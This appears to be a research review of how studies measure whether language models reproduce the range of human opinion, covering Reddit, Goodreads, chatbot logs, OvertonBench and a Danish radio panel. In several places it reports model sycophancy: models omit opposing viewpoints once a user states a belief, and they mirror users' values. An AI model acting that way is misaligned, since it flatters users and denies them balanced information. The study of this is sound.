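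The researchers split 1,000 human reviews of each book into sentences and had a program group the sentences by meaning. Each group is a topic, such as the book's ending or the time the author took to write it. A review's perspective is the mix of topics it discusses, so a review with two sentences about the plot and one about the prose is two-thirds plot and one-third prose. A second round of grouping sorted each book's reviews into five common perspectives.

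They then had five models write reviews of each book under three set-ups. The first was a plain request at a temperature of 0.7. The second was the same request at 1.5. In the third, each review came from a different persona. Topic coverage is the share of the human topics that appear at least once in a model's reviews of a book, and perspective coverage is the equivalent share of the five perspectives. In the table, each cell gives the plain, high-temperature and persona results in that order:

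| Model | Topic coverage (%) | Perspective coverage (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 41.4 / 51.9 / 65.5 | 35.9 / 40.8 / 50.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 71.8 / 76.9 / 97.9 | 28.5 / 29.1 / 33.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.8 / 76.1 / 92.2 | 31.7 / 36.4 / 38.4 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 72.7 / 83.8 / 75.6 | 43.4 / 51.6 / 39.5 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 59.3 / 74.4 / 69.1 | 38.4 / 44.7 / 44.4 |

Held-out human reviews covered 97.6% of the perspectives, while no model covered much more than half. Gemini had the highest topic coverage but the lowest perspective coverage. With personas, its reviews touched on nearly every topic people had raised, but on average fell into fewer than two of the five perspectives.

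In an invented example, ten people review a novel. Two write only about the plot, two about the characters, two about the prose, two about the ending and two about the romance. A model also writes ten reviews, each with one sentence on each of these five topics. Both sets cover all five topics and give each a fifth of the sentences, so the distance between their topic distributions is zero. Yet the people's reviews take five different perspectives, while the model's ten are essentially the same review.

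Topic coverage is also easy to achieve, since a topic counts as covered if one sentence in a hundred reviews mentions it. The researchers treat coverage as a measure of Overton pluralism, but Overton pluralism is a property of a single answer, and no reader sees all hundred reviews. Coverage is better read as the range of topics a model raises over many attempts. It doesn't show how often each topic comes up, and Majer and colleagues found that models gave rarer topics too little space even when they covered them.

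OLMo 2 1B, the smallest model, covered more topics than GPT-4.1 mini in every set-up, so the table doesn't show that larger models do better. This result is less impressive than it sounds, because a rambling review can touch on many topics by accident, and the test doesn't penalise sentences that no reader would have written. The same caution applies to the gains from a higher temperature.

Personas helped the three models from Google, Meta and OpenAI much more than a higher temperature did, but for the two OLMo models, a higher temperature usually helped more. The researchers labelled the topics and divided them into objective ones, such as plot, and subjective ones, such as enjoyment and emotional impact. Personas mainly increased coverage of the subjective topics. This kind of breakdown addresses a criticism in *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) that existing Overton studies don't discuss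 which topics models include or leave out.

The program computed the perspective scores by counting the sentences on each topic, without adjusting for the length of the review. Human reviews range from one line to several pages, while a model given the same prompt tends to write reviews of similar length. Some of the variety in the human scores may therefore come from differences in length, so the analysis is worth repeating with proportions instead of counts.

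A perspective in this study is a pattern of attention more than an opinion. Two readers who write only about the ending have the same perspective even if one loved it and the other hated it. The grouping sometimes separated praise from complaints, but the researchers also found sentences with opposite sentiments in the same group.

The star ratings capture that kind of disagreement better. Human reviewers gave an average of 3.52 stars, with a standard deviation of 1.30. GPT-4.1 mini's average was too high with the plain prompt, at 4.07, but almost the same as the human average with personas, at 3.48. However, the standard deviation with personas was only 0.70, so the model must have given far fewer very high and very low ratings than people did.

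## What distorts naturalistic data

A forum thread contains the opinions of people who use the site, opened the thread and decided to reply. Other readers then vote on the replies, AI companies train models on them, and researchers rewrite and sort them before scoring anything. Any of these steps can change which opinions the human reference includes and how much support they seem to have.

### Who uses the site

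In a 2026 survey of 5,511 US adults by Pew Research Center, 25% said that they ever used Reddit, the source of most of the threads described so far. The share varied widely between groups:

| | Share who use Reddit |
|---|---|
| Age | 18–29: 40%; 30–49: 35%; 50–64: 18%; 65 and over: 6% |
| Education | High school or less: 12%; some college: 27%; college graduates: 36% |
| Party, including people who lean towards it | Republicans: 20%; Democrats: 32% |
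| Gender | Men: 27%; women: 23% |

If the country had equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, about 62% of those who use Reddit would be Democrats. By these figures, the difference in Reddit use between US men and women is now small, although a reviewer of Mundada and colleagues' paper raised the site's "heavy male skew". But the figures describe the whole site, and r/AskPolitics and r/AmITheAsshole may attract quite different people.

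Even estimates of how many people use a site depend on how pollsters find their respondents. Pew's *Americans' Social Media Use 2025* (Gottfried and Park, 2025) reported that 26% of US adults used Reddit. In the same year, Verasight's *Fewer than half of Americans use Reddit* put the figure at 45%. Both surveys asked whether people ever used the site, and sampling error of a few points can't explain the difference. Verasight recruits part of its panel online, while Pew sent letters to a random sample of addresses, and nearly half of its respondents filled in the survey on paper. People who join an online panel probably spend more time on the internet than people who return a paper form.

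*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* acknowledges a similar selection on r/AmITheAsshole. The forum has over 22 million members, but they are people comfortable discussing private matters publicly in English, so their judgments probably reflect Western and especially Anglo-American norms. Mundada and colleagues also agreed to present their results as specific to the platform. Wu and Bodhwani consider a single platform an acceptable reference if researchers name the population. For Overton pluralism, they also want a record of who judged each view reasonable, because that determines whose range of views the test measures.

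### Who comments and who stays silent

Most people who read a thread don't reply, so a researcher who downloads it learns nothing about them. Oswald, Schulz and Lorenz-Spreen (2025), in *Disentangling participation in online political discussions with a collective field experiment*, avoided this problem by recruiting participants before the discussions began. They placed 520 US Reddit users in six private forums, started discussions of 20 political issues over four weeks, and surveyed everyone, including those who never commented. Only 331 participants commented, writing 17 or 18 comments each on average, and the most active wrote 114.

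Participants who found the discussions toxic, disrespectful or unconstructive were more likely to stay silent. But among those who commented, the ones who saw more toxicity wrote more. Men and people with a strong interest in politics also wrote more, as did people who felt their views were further from the group's. Paying some participants $2 for each day they commented made participation somewhat more equal, while reminding others to be civil did not.

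Suppose, to exaggerate the effect, that 100 people read the thread about cooking fish, and 80 of them think it was fair to ask the flatmate to stop. If 10% of those 80 reply, but 40% of the 20 who disagree do, the thread will have eight comments on each side. A model that calls the request fair 80% of the time would match the readers exactly, but it would be 30 percentage points off in a test against the thread.

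### Why reweighting rarely works

To weight a sample as pollsters do, researchers must know which group each person belongs to. Forum comments rarely include this information. In the Moral Dilemma Dataset, only a limited number of commenters had stated their age or gender.

The researchers therefore estimated the traits of the others from the forums they used. Earlier work had scored forums from −1 to +1 by how young or old, masculine or feminine, and left-wing or right-wing their users tended to be. A commenter's score is the average over the forums they posted in, weighted by the number of comments:

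score = Σ (comments in forum × forum's score) / Σ comments in forum

Someone with 30 comments in a forum scored 0.6 and 10 comments in a forum scored −0.2 gets a score of (18 − 2)/40 = 0.4. This score reflects the forums a person posts in, and it can be wrong about the person. A retired man who mostly posts in a forum for young mothers would be classified as a young woman. The researchers didn't infer religion or cultural background because they considered inferring them unethical, although both could matter a great deal to a moral judgment.

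Weighting would make estimates less precise even with perfect information. Suppose people over 65 make up 20% of the population but only one of a thread's 32 commenters. Each person's weight is their group's share of the population divided by its share of the commenters, so the commenter over 65 has a weight of 6.4 and everyone else has a weight of 0.83. One comment then accounts for a fifth of the result, and by the formula for effective sample size given earlier, the 32 comments carry about as much information as 16 or 17 equally weighted ones.

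Demographic weighting also wouldn't correct for the absence of people who don't comment. Oswald and colleagues found no significant demographic differences between people who commented and people who didn't. The two groups differed in how they perceived the discussion, which census data don't include. Two women of the same age, education and party may differ in whether they are willing to argue with strangers, and weighting by those traits would treat the views of the one who comments as representing both.

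*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* describes its results as a conservative lower bound on how well models match people, because information about the commenters is missing. That seems too favorable to the models, since they learned from large amounts of Reddit text and could well match the forum's users better than they match the general public.

### What a vote measures

A comment's score depends on how many people saw it as well as on how many liked it. In the fish thread, "Not wrong. You live there too" had a score of 120, and the comment about the flatmate's family background had 30. Suppose 1,000 people read the first, which appeared within minutes, and 100 read the second, which appeared the next day. The first would have gained 12 points per 100 readers and the second 30, so the second did better among its readers despite its lower score. A downloaded thread doesn't show this because it doesn't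 include the number of readers.

Earlier votes also influence later ones, as Muchnik, Aral and Taylor's experiment showed. An early upvote makes a comment look popular and, if the site shows high-scoring comments first, brings it more readers.

Votes may also affect who keeps commenting. In Oswald and colleagues' forums, participants whose earlier comments had received more upvotes than downvotes tended to write more the next day. The researchers didn't assign these votes at random, so keener participants may simply have written better comments. But if approval does encourage people to continue, counting comments instead of votes won't remove the influence of votes.

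Readers also vote for reasons other than agreement. If someone wrote "She pays rent, so she can cook what she likes, cod willing", some of the upvotes would be for the pun. PluralEval would assign the comment's whole score to the opinion that the flatmate may cook what she likes.

A reviewer asked Mundada and colleagues whether they normalised the scores before adding them up. They replied that this was unnecessary because they only compared viewpoints within the same thread. That deals with differences in traffic between threads, but one comment can still get far more readers than another in the same thread.

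This probably has only a limited effect on their findings. The main result on sycophancy concerns coverage, which gives every viewpoint equal weight. Votes matter in the task where the model picks the more popular of two viewpoints, but random errors in the votes would make the effect of a stated belief look smaller than it is. If the votes put a tenth of the pairs in the wrong order, independently of the model's choice, the measured drop in accuracy of 6.2 points would correspond to a real drop of about 7.8. Using the votes to estimate what share of people hold each view would be much harder to defend.

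### What the models have already read

Public forums and review sites are also training data, so contamination is a serious possibility. Its effect on an opinion test is hard to predict, because a model that memorised every comment in a thread could reproduce the proportions of opinion perfectly, while one that memorised only the winning verdict would look more one-sided than it otherwise would.

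Majer and colleagues looked for Goodreads reviews in DCLM, a large collection of web pages used to train the OLMo models and probably others. They found 25,831 Goodreads pages, which they estimate contain about 150,000 reviews. They matched these pages to 14,873 books, which have 16.1 million reviews in total, and DCLM contained about 0.82% of those reviews. Of the 100 books in their experiment, 77 appeared in DCLM, with 612 pages that each contained a single review.

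The share of reviews in the collection varied widely from book to book. For about a third of the matched books, the collection had more than 5% of the reviews, and for an eighth it had less than 0.1%. At the average rate, about 12 of the 1,500 human reviews that the researchers used for each book would have been in the training data, but the number for any particular book could be much higher or lower.

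Majer and colleagues ran this check to show that the models had been trained on enough reviews to reproduce varied perspectives. It shows that OLMo's training data included readers' opinions of most of the books. It is weaker evidence that the data covered the full range of opinion on each book, since 612 pages across 77 books is about eight per book. Book pages with several reviews, and an estimated 300,000 or more reviews on other sites, would increase the number of reviews per book.

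The contamination check has two gaps. A model may not remember a review that appears in its training data, and the researchers didn't test whether any model could recite one. They also searched only one collection, so we don't know what OpenAI or Google used. But remembering human reviews should have helped the models produce varied perspectives, and they produced few, so contamination is an unlikely explanation for the lack of variety.

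New material protects against memorisation better than a search of old material, at least for a while. The posts in the Moral Dilemma Dataset date from July to December 2024. Several of the models tested on them, including Llama 3 and Claude 3 Opus, came out before July, so they can't have memorised these posts, although they may have been trained on thousands of similar ones. A company training a model today could include all of the dataset's posts in its training data.

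### Rewriting the dilemmas

The Moral Dilemma Dataset uses neutral retellings by GPT-4o-mini to keep models from siding with the narrator, and to keep models trained on Reddit from repeating remembered patterns instead of judging the case. GPT-4o-mini then checked three times whether each retelling still resembled content from r/AmITheAsshole, and the dataset includes only the 7.2% that it never flagged.

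To check that the retellings were faithful, they recruited 100 people and randomly assigned each to read either five original posts or five retellings. Everyone answered multiple-choice questions about who the narrator was, what kind of dispute it was, how many people it involved and which action was in question. Between 86% and 92% of the answers from readers of the retellings matched the most common answer from readers of the originals.

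The retellings therefore mostly preserved the basic facts. But the check didn't ask anyone whether the narrator had behaved badly, which is the judgment the dataset records. The commenters who gave the human verdicts read the original posts, while the models read the retellings. If the original fish post had called the flatmate's food "disgusting" and the retelling left this out, the commenters might have condemned the narrator for an insult the model never saw, and the score would count the difference as the model's error.

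The retellings may also make it unclear whom to judge. One published example describes a 16-year-old cashier whose older sister, a supervisor at the same restaurant, writes her up for breaking a rule she didn't know about. The question is whether "the main actor's behavior" is acceptable, and a reader could reasonably take either sister to be the main actor. The forum's commenters always knew they were judging whoever wrote the post. A better check would have a new group of people judge both the original posts and the retellings, which would show how much the rewriting alone changes opinion.

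The filter raises a different problem, because it removes the most typical dilemmas. GPT-4o-mini still flagged more than nine in ten as forum content after the rewriting, so the remaining ones are those it found least characteristic of the forum. Recognition is also an imperfect test of memory, since a model can recognise the forum's style without remembering the post, or fail to recognise a post it does remember. Nor does the small share that survived show that the filter was careful, because if the model had flagged texts at random 58% of the time, about 7% (0.42³) would have passed all three rounds.

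The paper also doesn't explain why the five bands of agreement are almost equal in size, and the filter would not make them so. Equal bands are useful for comparing performance across levels of agreement, but they make a model's average score a poor guide to its performance on a typical day's posts. If 80% of those posts fell in the band with the most agreement and 5% in each of the others, a model that always gave the majority verdict would have an average gap of 0.10, compared with 0.25 when the bands are equal.

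The dataset contains real conflicts and real people's verdicts, which the invented dilemmas lacked. But one model both wrote the text that the tested models read and chose which cases to keep. I would treat the results by band as good evidence about these 1,618 cases, but the overall average as a poor estimate for the forum as a whole.

### Errors in sorting and matching

Researchers who extract viewpoints from comments also depend on a model to read them correctly. *PERSPECTRA* found that models often misread concessions, where a writer grants the other side a point before disagreeing. For example, a model could file the first half of "Yes, she pays rent, but the smell gets into everything" under "the flatmate may cook what she likes" and count a critic of the flatmate as a supporter.

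Grouping introduces further errors. Majer and colleagues tested their groups of review sentences by asking GPT-4.1 to pick out the one sentence in five that came from a different group. It was right 94.6% of the time when the other four were typical of their group and the odd one came from a random other group. It was right 72.4% of the time when the four were random members of their group and the odd one came from the most similar group. Guessing would be right 20% of the time, so the groups are meaningful, but similar ones overlap.

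The last step is to decide whether a model's reply contains a given viewpoint. PluralEval uses an LLM judge for this, and Mundada and colleagues had two people check 100 of its decisions, in a sample balanced between matches and non-matches. The judge agreed with them 80% of the time, compared with about 50% for random guessing. In most of the disagreements, the judge was too lenient and accepted an opinion on the same topic that made a subtly different point.

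The authors replied that this leniency applies to every model, so it doesn't affect comparisons between them. That is true only if the judge is equally lenient towards each model. Suppose it recognises every viewpoint that a reply really contains, and wrongly credits the reply with a share f of the viewpoints it lacks. Then

measured coverage = true coverage + f × (1 − true coverage)

If f is 0.3 for two models with true coverage of 0.2 and 0.4, they score 0.44 and 0.58. The order is right, although the difference has shrunk from 0.20 to 0.14. But a model that writes vague replies may benefit more from a lenient judge than one that writes precise ones:

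| | True coverage | f | Measured coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precise model | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.52 |
| Vague model | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.58 |

These figures are invented, and 100 pairs are too few to estimate f reliably for each model. Poole-Dayan and colleagues tested their automated judge more directly by comparing its ranking of models with that of human raters, and found a rank correlation of 0.88. PluralEval needs a similar check before anyone relies on small differences between models.

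The judge's leniency affects the sycophancy result less, because that result compares each model with itself. Leniency could still vary between replies to neutral users and to users who state a belief. But if the judge mistakes a reworded version of the user's opinion for an opposing one, it will count some lost viewpoints as present, and the measured effect will be smaller than the true one.

### Old opinions and AI-written ones

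A thread records what people thought when they wrote it. Pandita and Homan (2026) note that people sometimes disagree even with their own earlier judgments. In Oswald and colleagues' experiment, participants moved slightly to the left on average over four weeks and became less hostile to the other party. The experiment had no comparison group without discussions, so outside events may have caused these changes. Either way, participants' comments from the first week were a little out of date by the fourth.

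A site's users change as well. Gottfried and Park report that the share of US adults who use Reddit rose from 18% in 2021 to 26% in 2025, although Pew changed its survey method in between. Rijo (2026), in *Reddit ad revenue gains 54% to $847m as daily users stall*, reports 130.3 million daily users in the third quarter of 2026 and a fall in visits from search engines in October. If fewer people arrive from search, regular users may make up more of the audience, and that alone may make new threads differ from old ones.

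Chatbots may have written some of the comments in recent threads. Majer and colleagues avoided this problem by using reviews from 2017 or earlier, but this meant comparing models from 2024 and 2025 with much older opinions. The comments in the Moral Dilemma Dataset come from late 2024, when chatbots were in wide use, and the paper doesn't describe any check for AI-written comments.

AI-written comments would make models look more representative than they are. Let h be the share of people who find some behaviour acceptable, m the model's share, and a the fraction of comments that come from AI. If those comments have the same split as the model's answers, the thread's share is (1 − a)h + am, and

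measured gap = (1 − a) × |h − m|

If AI wrote a fifth of the comments and its answers matched those of the model under test, a true gap of 0.30 would be measured as 0.24. The model would seem to have improved because the reference comments had become more like its answers. If the chatbots that wrote the comments answered differently from the model, the measured gap could be too large or too small.

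### Consent and privacy

People who post on a public forum have agreed to let strangers read their words, but usually nobody has asked them whether those words can be used for research. Oswald and colleagues did get informed consent from their participants, including for the collection of comments they made elsewhere on Reddit, and an ethics board approved the study. Getting consent from hundreds of thousands of commenters is hard.

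The Moral Dilemma Dataset leaves out usernames and other identifying details, and contains retellings instead of the original posts. The accompanying paper states that the data collection complied with Reddit's terms of service and its rules for automated access. Some privacy risk remains, because the published examples still include people's ages, family relationships and detailed accounts of events, and several are about teenagers. For example, a relative might recognise the story of the two sisters at the restaurant.

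Protecting privacy in this way also makes the dataset harder to check, because other researchers don't have the original posts and can't see what the retellings left out.

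## Real questions and recruited people

Researchers can avoid some of the problems with forum data by taking only the questions from real use and recruiting people to answer them. Recruits have agreed to take part, the researchers know who they are, and everyone answers, including those who would have stayed silent in a thread. Few projects do both. Some have real questions but almost no human opinions, and others recruited people but rarely had them answer the same question as one another.

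### Requests that people typed into chatbots

People often ask chatbots to write essays, articles and speeches. If a model always favours the same side of an issue, many readers will see only that side. Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2026) built *IssueBench* to test for this. They started with 1.77 million opening messages from five collections of chatbot conversations, including WildChat, and used GPT-4 to help find about 32,100 English messages on political matters. They grouped these by topic and drew up 212 issues, such as AI regulation, the legalization of marijuana and domestic violence. Each issue has a neutral wording, a favourable wording ("capitalism being good") and an unfavourable wording ("capitalism being bad").

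About 8,700 of the messages asked for help with writing. Four graduate students turned these into templates by replacing the subject with a blank. They kept the original spelling but removed words that showed which side the user was on. For example, a misspelt request for a positive poem about Donald Trump's indictment became "write me a poeem about [blank]". Combining the 3,916 different templates with every issue in all three wordings gives 2,490,576 prompts, of which the experiments used 636,000.

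Because every issue goes into the same templates, differences between issues can't come from how users ask about them. But this control makes the prompts less realistic. In 54.3% of the templates, the students had to change more than the subject, and users never typed most of the combinations. For example, the full set includes a request for a "very bad and chaotic rap" about domestic violence. In WildSCOPE, the user's stance made models leave out opposing views. Neutral wordings remove that stance, so their results describe replies to people who don't reveal their opinion.

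Another model sorted each reply into one of five stances, from only favourable to only unfavourable, or marked it as a refusal. When its labels were checked against human ones, it sometimes confused "only" with "mostly" but almost never mistook support for opposition. With neutral wording, each of the ten models tested gave the same stance in at least half of its replies on more than 70% of the issues. GPT-4o-mini did so on 180 of the 212 issues, and on 111 of those it consistently took a side. Taking a side is sometimes desirable, since few people want a balanced essay on domestic violence. But GPT-4o-mini also consistently favoured gender-inclusive language, on which Americans disagree.

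When the wording specified a side, GPT-4o-mini usually took that side. On 77 favourably worded issues and 86 unfavourably worded ones, most of its replies also mentioned a point from the other side. Röttger and colleagues treat this as a mild distortion of what the user asked for, whereas a researcher testing for Overton pluralism would treat it as a strength.

IssueBench has human opinions on only 20 of its 212 issues. They come from iSideWith, a website where visitors vote on political questions. The researchers scored voters and models on each issue from −1 to 1 by subtracting the share against from the share in favour. On average, the models' scores were 0.27 away from those of Democratic voters and 0.77 away from those of Republicans. This is good evidence that the models lean Democratic on those 20 issues, although the site's visitors are a self-selected group.

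However, the subtraction hides disagreement. Voters who split 50–50 score 0, and so does a model that writes half its essays for each side. A model that always writes a neutral essay also scores 0, even though its distribution of answers differs from the voters'. The "neutral" label also doesn't show whether an essay sets out both sides or avoids them.

### Values expressed in real conversations

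Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025), in *Values in the Wild*, analysed conversations directly instead of turning them into prompts. The researchers work at Anthropic, which makes Claude, and started with 700,000 Claude conversations from one week in February 2025. Claude models picked out 308,210 in which the reply depended more on interpretation than on facts, and listed the values that Claude and the user expressed. For example, if a user complained about their role at work and Claude suggested reshaping it, the list might include "personal agency".

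The researchers found 3,307 different values for Claude and 2,483 for users. Claude's were more concentrated, with helpfulness in 23.4% of conversations and professionalism in 22.9%. The users' most common value, authenticity, appeared in only 3.8%. The two lists aren't comparable, so this difference doesn't necessarily reflect the loss of variety that other tests have found. The researchers inferred some of Claude's values from its choices, but to protect users' privacy, they counted only the values that users stated outright. An assistant will also usually appear helpful, whatever opinions it expresses.

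The study's main advantage is that it describes replies people actually received. Claude supported the user's values, strongly or mildly, in about 43% of conversations and resisted them in about 5%. Claude expressed the same value as the user in a fifth of the supportive conversations where the user displayed one. Huang and colleagues leave open whether this mirroring is appropriate responsiveness or sycophancy.

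To settle that, a researcher would need to know what other people think about the user's topic. A chatbot conversation usually records only one person's views, so both studies lack a human opinion distribution for their questions, apart from the 20 issues with iSideWith votes. Outsiders would also find it hard to repeat *Values in the Wild*, because its method needs access to a company's private conversations. Claude both wrote the replies and identified the values in them, though human reviewers judged 98.8% of the values they checked to be accurate.

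### People who bring their own questions

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, through Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay. Participants first described themselves and what they wanted from a chatbot. The researchers then asked them to hold six conversations with language models: two about anything, two about something important to them, and two about something people in their community or country would disagree on.

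Up to four models replied to each opening message. The participant rated every reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect" and continued the conversation with the highest-rated model. The 8,011 conversations cover 21 models. Each conversation is linked to the participant's profile, so a researcher can check whether a model satisfies older people less than younger ones, which anonymous chat logs don't allow.

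The survey also shows that people disagree about how much a chatbot should reflect their values. Participants rated the importance of different qualities on a scale from 0 to 100. Qualities such as factual accuracy and fluency averaged 86 to 89, with fairly little variation, while reflecting the participant's values averaged 54, with a standard deviation of 26.

PRISM's questions are partly natural, because participants chose them, but they did so for a study and often after being instructed to raise something personal or controversial. A bigger limitation for measuring disagreement is that people rarely asked the same thing. One participant asked whether it is rude to block someone on Facebook because they love Trump and you don't. PRISM records how that person rated the replies, but not what the other 1,499 participants think.

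### Sixty questions put to 1,208 people

Poole-Dayan and colleagues filled this gap for 45 of PRISM's questions, including the one about Facebook, and added 15 on US politics. Their benchmark, OvertonBench, is the most complete example of the design.

For each of their three questions, participants wrote an opinion of 75 to 300 characters, rated the eight models' replies from 1 to 5 in random order, and voted "agree", "disagree" or "neutral" on at least ten opinions written by others. About 60 people answered each question, and participants gave 28,992 ratings in total.

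A program groups people by their votes. It records agreement as 1, disagreement as −1 and a neutral vote as 0, and compares two people only on statements both voted on. It then chooses the number of groups that separates people best. Nobody has to decide in advance how many sides a question has or interpret what participants wrote. The program found an average of 7.1 groups per PRISM question and 9.6 per political question.

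The first participants needed something to vote on, so the researchers supplied opening statements. The statements for the political questions came from people in a pilot study, while an OpenAI model wrote those for the PRISM questions, imitating the style and values of pilot participants. These statements don't count as anyone's opinion, but they affect which disagreements the votes can reveal.

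When participants voted on statements by members of their own group, they approved of 85% of them, compared with 49% of statements by other people. The program used these same votes to form the groups, which weakens the result as evidence that the groups reflect real differences in perspective, though the researchers treat it as strong evidence. A better check would form the groups from half of the statements and test them on the other half.

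The table gives the main results, with coverage both unweighted and weighted by the number of people who hold each viewpoint.

| | Coverage | Weighted coverage |
|---|---|---|
| One viewpoint covered per question (the largest, for weighted coverage) | 0.169 | 0.524 |
| The eight models | 0.35–0.41 | 0.43–0.53 |
| Viewpoints covered by at least one of the eight models | 0.687 | 0.768 |

The models covered at least twice as many viewpoints as a reply that satisfied only one group per question would. But by weighted coverage, only DeepSeek V3 did better than a reply that always satisfied the largest group, and only slightly. Most differences between models could be due to chance. In unweighted coverage, only Gemma 3 27B differed significantly from the average, and it scored lower.

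A better reply could exceed the pooled score of 0.687 by covering viewpoints that all eight models missed. The pooled score could also overstate what a single reply combining the eight would achieve. Nobody rated such a reply, and a person who felt represented by one text might feel less so if it were combined with seven others.

### Viewpoints with one holder

Many of the groups are tiny. On a question about Russia as an ally, Claude 3.7 Sonnet covered four of eight viewpoints, a coverage of 0.50, but only 6.8% of participants held those four. With about 60 people per question, that is about four people, probably one per viewpoint.

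Very small groups can have a large effect on the coverage score. On gay conversion therapy, Claude covered two of 13 viewpoints and o4-mini covered five, so their coverage was 0.15 and 0.38. Their weighted coverage, which counts each viewpoint by the number of people who hold it, was 0.82 and 0.87, a difference of about three people. Each of the three may have held a rare but reasonable view or voted carelessly.

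Chance also affects small groups more than large ones. Suppose half the people who hold any given view rate a reply 5 and the other half rate it 2, for an average of 3.5, below the cutoff of 4. A group of one person would pass half the time, while a group of 40 would pass only about 2% of the time. This may partly explain why the models so often failed to cover the largest group.

### Where to put the cutoff

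Poole-Dayan and colleagues also tried cutoffs of 3.6, 3.7, 3.8 and 3.9 to test whether the cutoff of 4 affected the results. The top three models stayed the same, and the researchers describe the ranking as highly robust. However, the typical rank correlation with the original order (Kendall's tau) was 0.64, which for eight models means that about five of the 28 pairs of models switched order.

The test also couldn't affect groups of one or two people, because ratings are whole numbers and neither a single rating nor the average of two can fall between 3.6 and 4. Some of the stability therefore results from the small group sizes. The researchers didn't try a stricter cutoff, such as 4.5, which would show how many groups felt almost fully represented. Repeating the analysis without single-person groups would also be useful.

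### Feeling represented and being represented

OvertonBench measures whether people feel represented by a reply, which may differ from whether the reply contains their view. Suppose a model writes, "Some people want stricter gun laws to reduce violence, while others consider them a violation of a constitutional right." One supporter of stricter laws might give this a 5 because it includes their view. Another might give it a 2 because it treats an opinion they consider dangerous as equally good. A third might give a different reply a 5 because it is friendly and well written, even though it leaves out their main reason.

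The results on gun control suggest that this is a real problem. Seven of the eight models were counted as covering no viewpoint, not even the majority's support for stricter laws. The question mentions stricter gun control, so it is unlikely that all seven replies left that position out. Many supporters probably wanted the reply to agree with them or to give their particular reasons.

People's ratings still provide information that a list of claims can't. A reply may mention a view but caricature it, and the people who hold the view are the most likely to notice. These impressions don't always depend on party. Stanford's business school describes research in which both Democrats and Republicans saw the models from Elon Musk's company xAI as having the second-strongest left-leaning slant.

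Before participants rate a reply, researchers could ask them to mark the sentence in it that states their view. A low rating would then suggest that the reply treated their view badly if they had marked a sentence, or left it out if they had found nothing to mark. Leaving a view out is the clearer failure of Overton pluralism.

### Predicting the ratings

Researchers can reuse participants' opinions and votes, but the ratings apply only to the replies participants read. Testing one more model on all 60 questions with the same number of people would take about 3,600 new ratings. To avoid this, Poole-Dayan and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro predict ratings for the 15 political questions. For each prediction, they gave it the participant's written opinion and ratings of the other seven replies to the same question.

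Gemini's predictions were off by an average of 0.66 points on the five-point scale. Using the participant's average rating of the other seven replies as the prediction gave an error of 0.70, so Gemini added little to those ratings, and the automated version still depends on people who have rated other models' replies.

The rank correlation of 0.88 between the automated and human results is also less impressive than it sounds, because seven of the eight models kept their human ratings in every comparison. The researchers replaced one model's human ratings with predictions and recalculated the scores. They did this for each model in turn and averaged the correlations.

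Ranking all eight models by their predicted scores instead gives a correlation of only about 0.26 with the human ranking. Claude 3.7 Sonnet accounts for much of the disagreement, because it ranked seventh in people's ratings and first in Gemini's predictions. Without Claude, the correlation is about 0.68. Gemini overestimated Claude's coverage by 0.10, while the best and worst models were only 0.14 apart in the human results.

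Errors of this size matter if developers use the automated score to judge their progress. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026), for example, used OvertonBench's questions and an LLM judge to evaluate models, including some trained to express a wider range of views. The paper changed the judge's instructions to suit these models and calls this an adjusted evaluation, so its scores aren't comparable with those from human ratings.

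### Advice from a radio panel

*Naturalistic measure of social norms alignment* (Kostiuk, Enevoldsen and colleagues, 2026) uses real questions and answers from 347 episodes of *Sara og Monopolet*, a Danish radio programme that has run since 2003. Listeners send in personal dilemmas, and a panel of usually three guests discusses what they should do. The programme invites the guests, who are mostly celebrities and other public figures, so they were not recruited for research as OvertonBench's participants were.

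The dataset has 3,023 dilemmas. In one, a listener's partner, Finn, still sees his ex-girlfriend Pia but mentions it only when asked. The listener doesn't want to forbid the meetings but feels that Finn is keeping them secret. The model being tested receives the dilemma and a question such as "What should I do?", but no answer options. Real dilemmas in this form give a model few clues that it is taking a test. The programme exists mainly as audio, so models are less likely to have seen the panel's advice in training.

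Language models transcribed the recordings, extracted about eight pieces of advice per dilemma, and labeled each by whether the panel recommended or discouraged it. Another model then matched these with the advice in the tested model's reply. Two pieces match if they involve the same actions in the same order, under the same conditions and with the same people.

Kostiuk and colleagues calculate two scores from these matches:

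stated agreement = matches with the same stance / (model's pieces of advice + panel's pieces of advice)

explicit agreement = matches with the same stance / all matches

The first score penalises long replies. Suppose the panel gives eight pieces of advice. A model that gives five, four of which match, scores 4/13, or 0.31. A model that gives 15, six of which match, scores 6/23, or 0.26, although it includes more of the panel's advice. If each piece can match only one other, a perfect copy of the panel's advice scores 0.5, because the denominator counts both copies. The average of the two scores could then be at most 0.75.

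Mistral Small 3.2 had the highest average, at 0.568. Gemma 3 27B, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash all scored about 0.52, and Odin Large, from a Danish company, scored 0.484. The researchers were surprised that a small model did best, and found that it tended to give shorter replies than the larger Mistral model, which often produced long lists. The formula may therefore explain part of its advantage. Gemma also did the matching, which could have favoured its own replies.

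### What three people can stand for

Three people are too few to show reliably how a country divides on a particular dilemma. Suppose 20% of Danes would advise the listener to leave Finn. A random panel of three Danes would include nobody with that view 51% of the time (0.8³). Even if all three gave a clear verdict, the measured share could only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%.

The guests are also neither randomly chosen nor independent. They hear one another's arguments, and Kostiuk and colleagues acknowledge that guests may avoid controversial opinions on a public broadcast. The programme's editors may prefer entertaining dilemmas to typical ones. The researchers still say the panel's advice reflects "broad and diverse consensus", which is too strong a claim for a conversation between three public figures.

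The panels are more informative together, because 347 episodes with three guests each make about 1,000 guest appearances. A model that often agrees with them probably gives advice that Danish public figures consider acceptable to give on the radio. Such advice reflects a real social norm, but it doesn't show how much Danes disagree. To measure that, researchers could take some of the same dilemmas and put each one to 60 recruited Danes. They could also compare two panels' advice on the same dilemma, since a score of 0.568 may be close to what a second panel would get.

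### Cost and the choice of participants

Recruiting people is affordable for a single study. Kirk and colleagues paid £9 an hour for a task that took 70 minutes on average, so paying 1,500 participants cost about £15,750, excluding the website's fees and the researchers' time. Poole-Dayan and colleagues paid $13 an hour.

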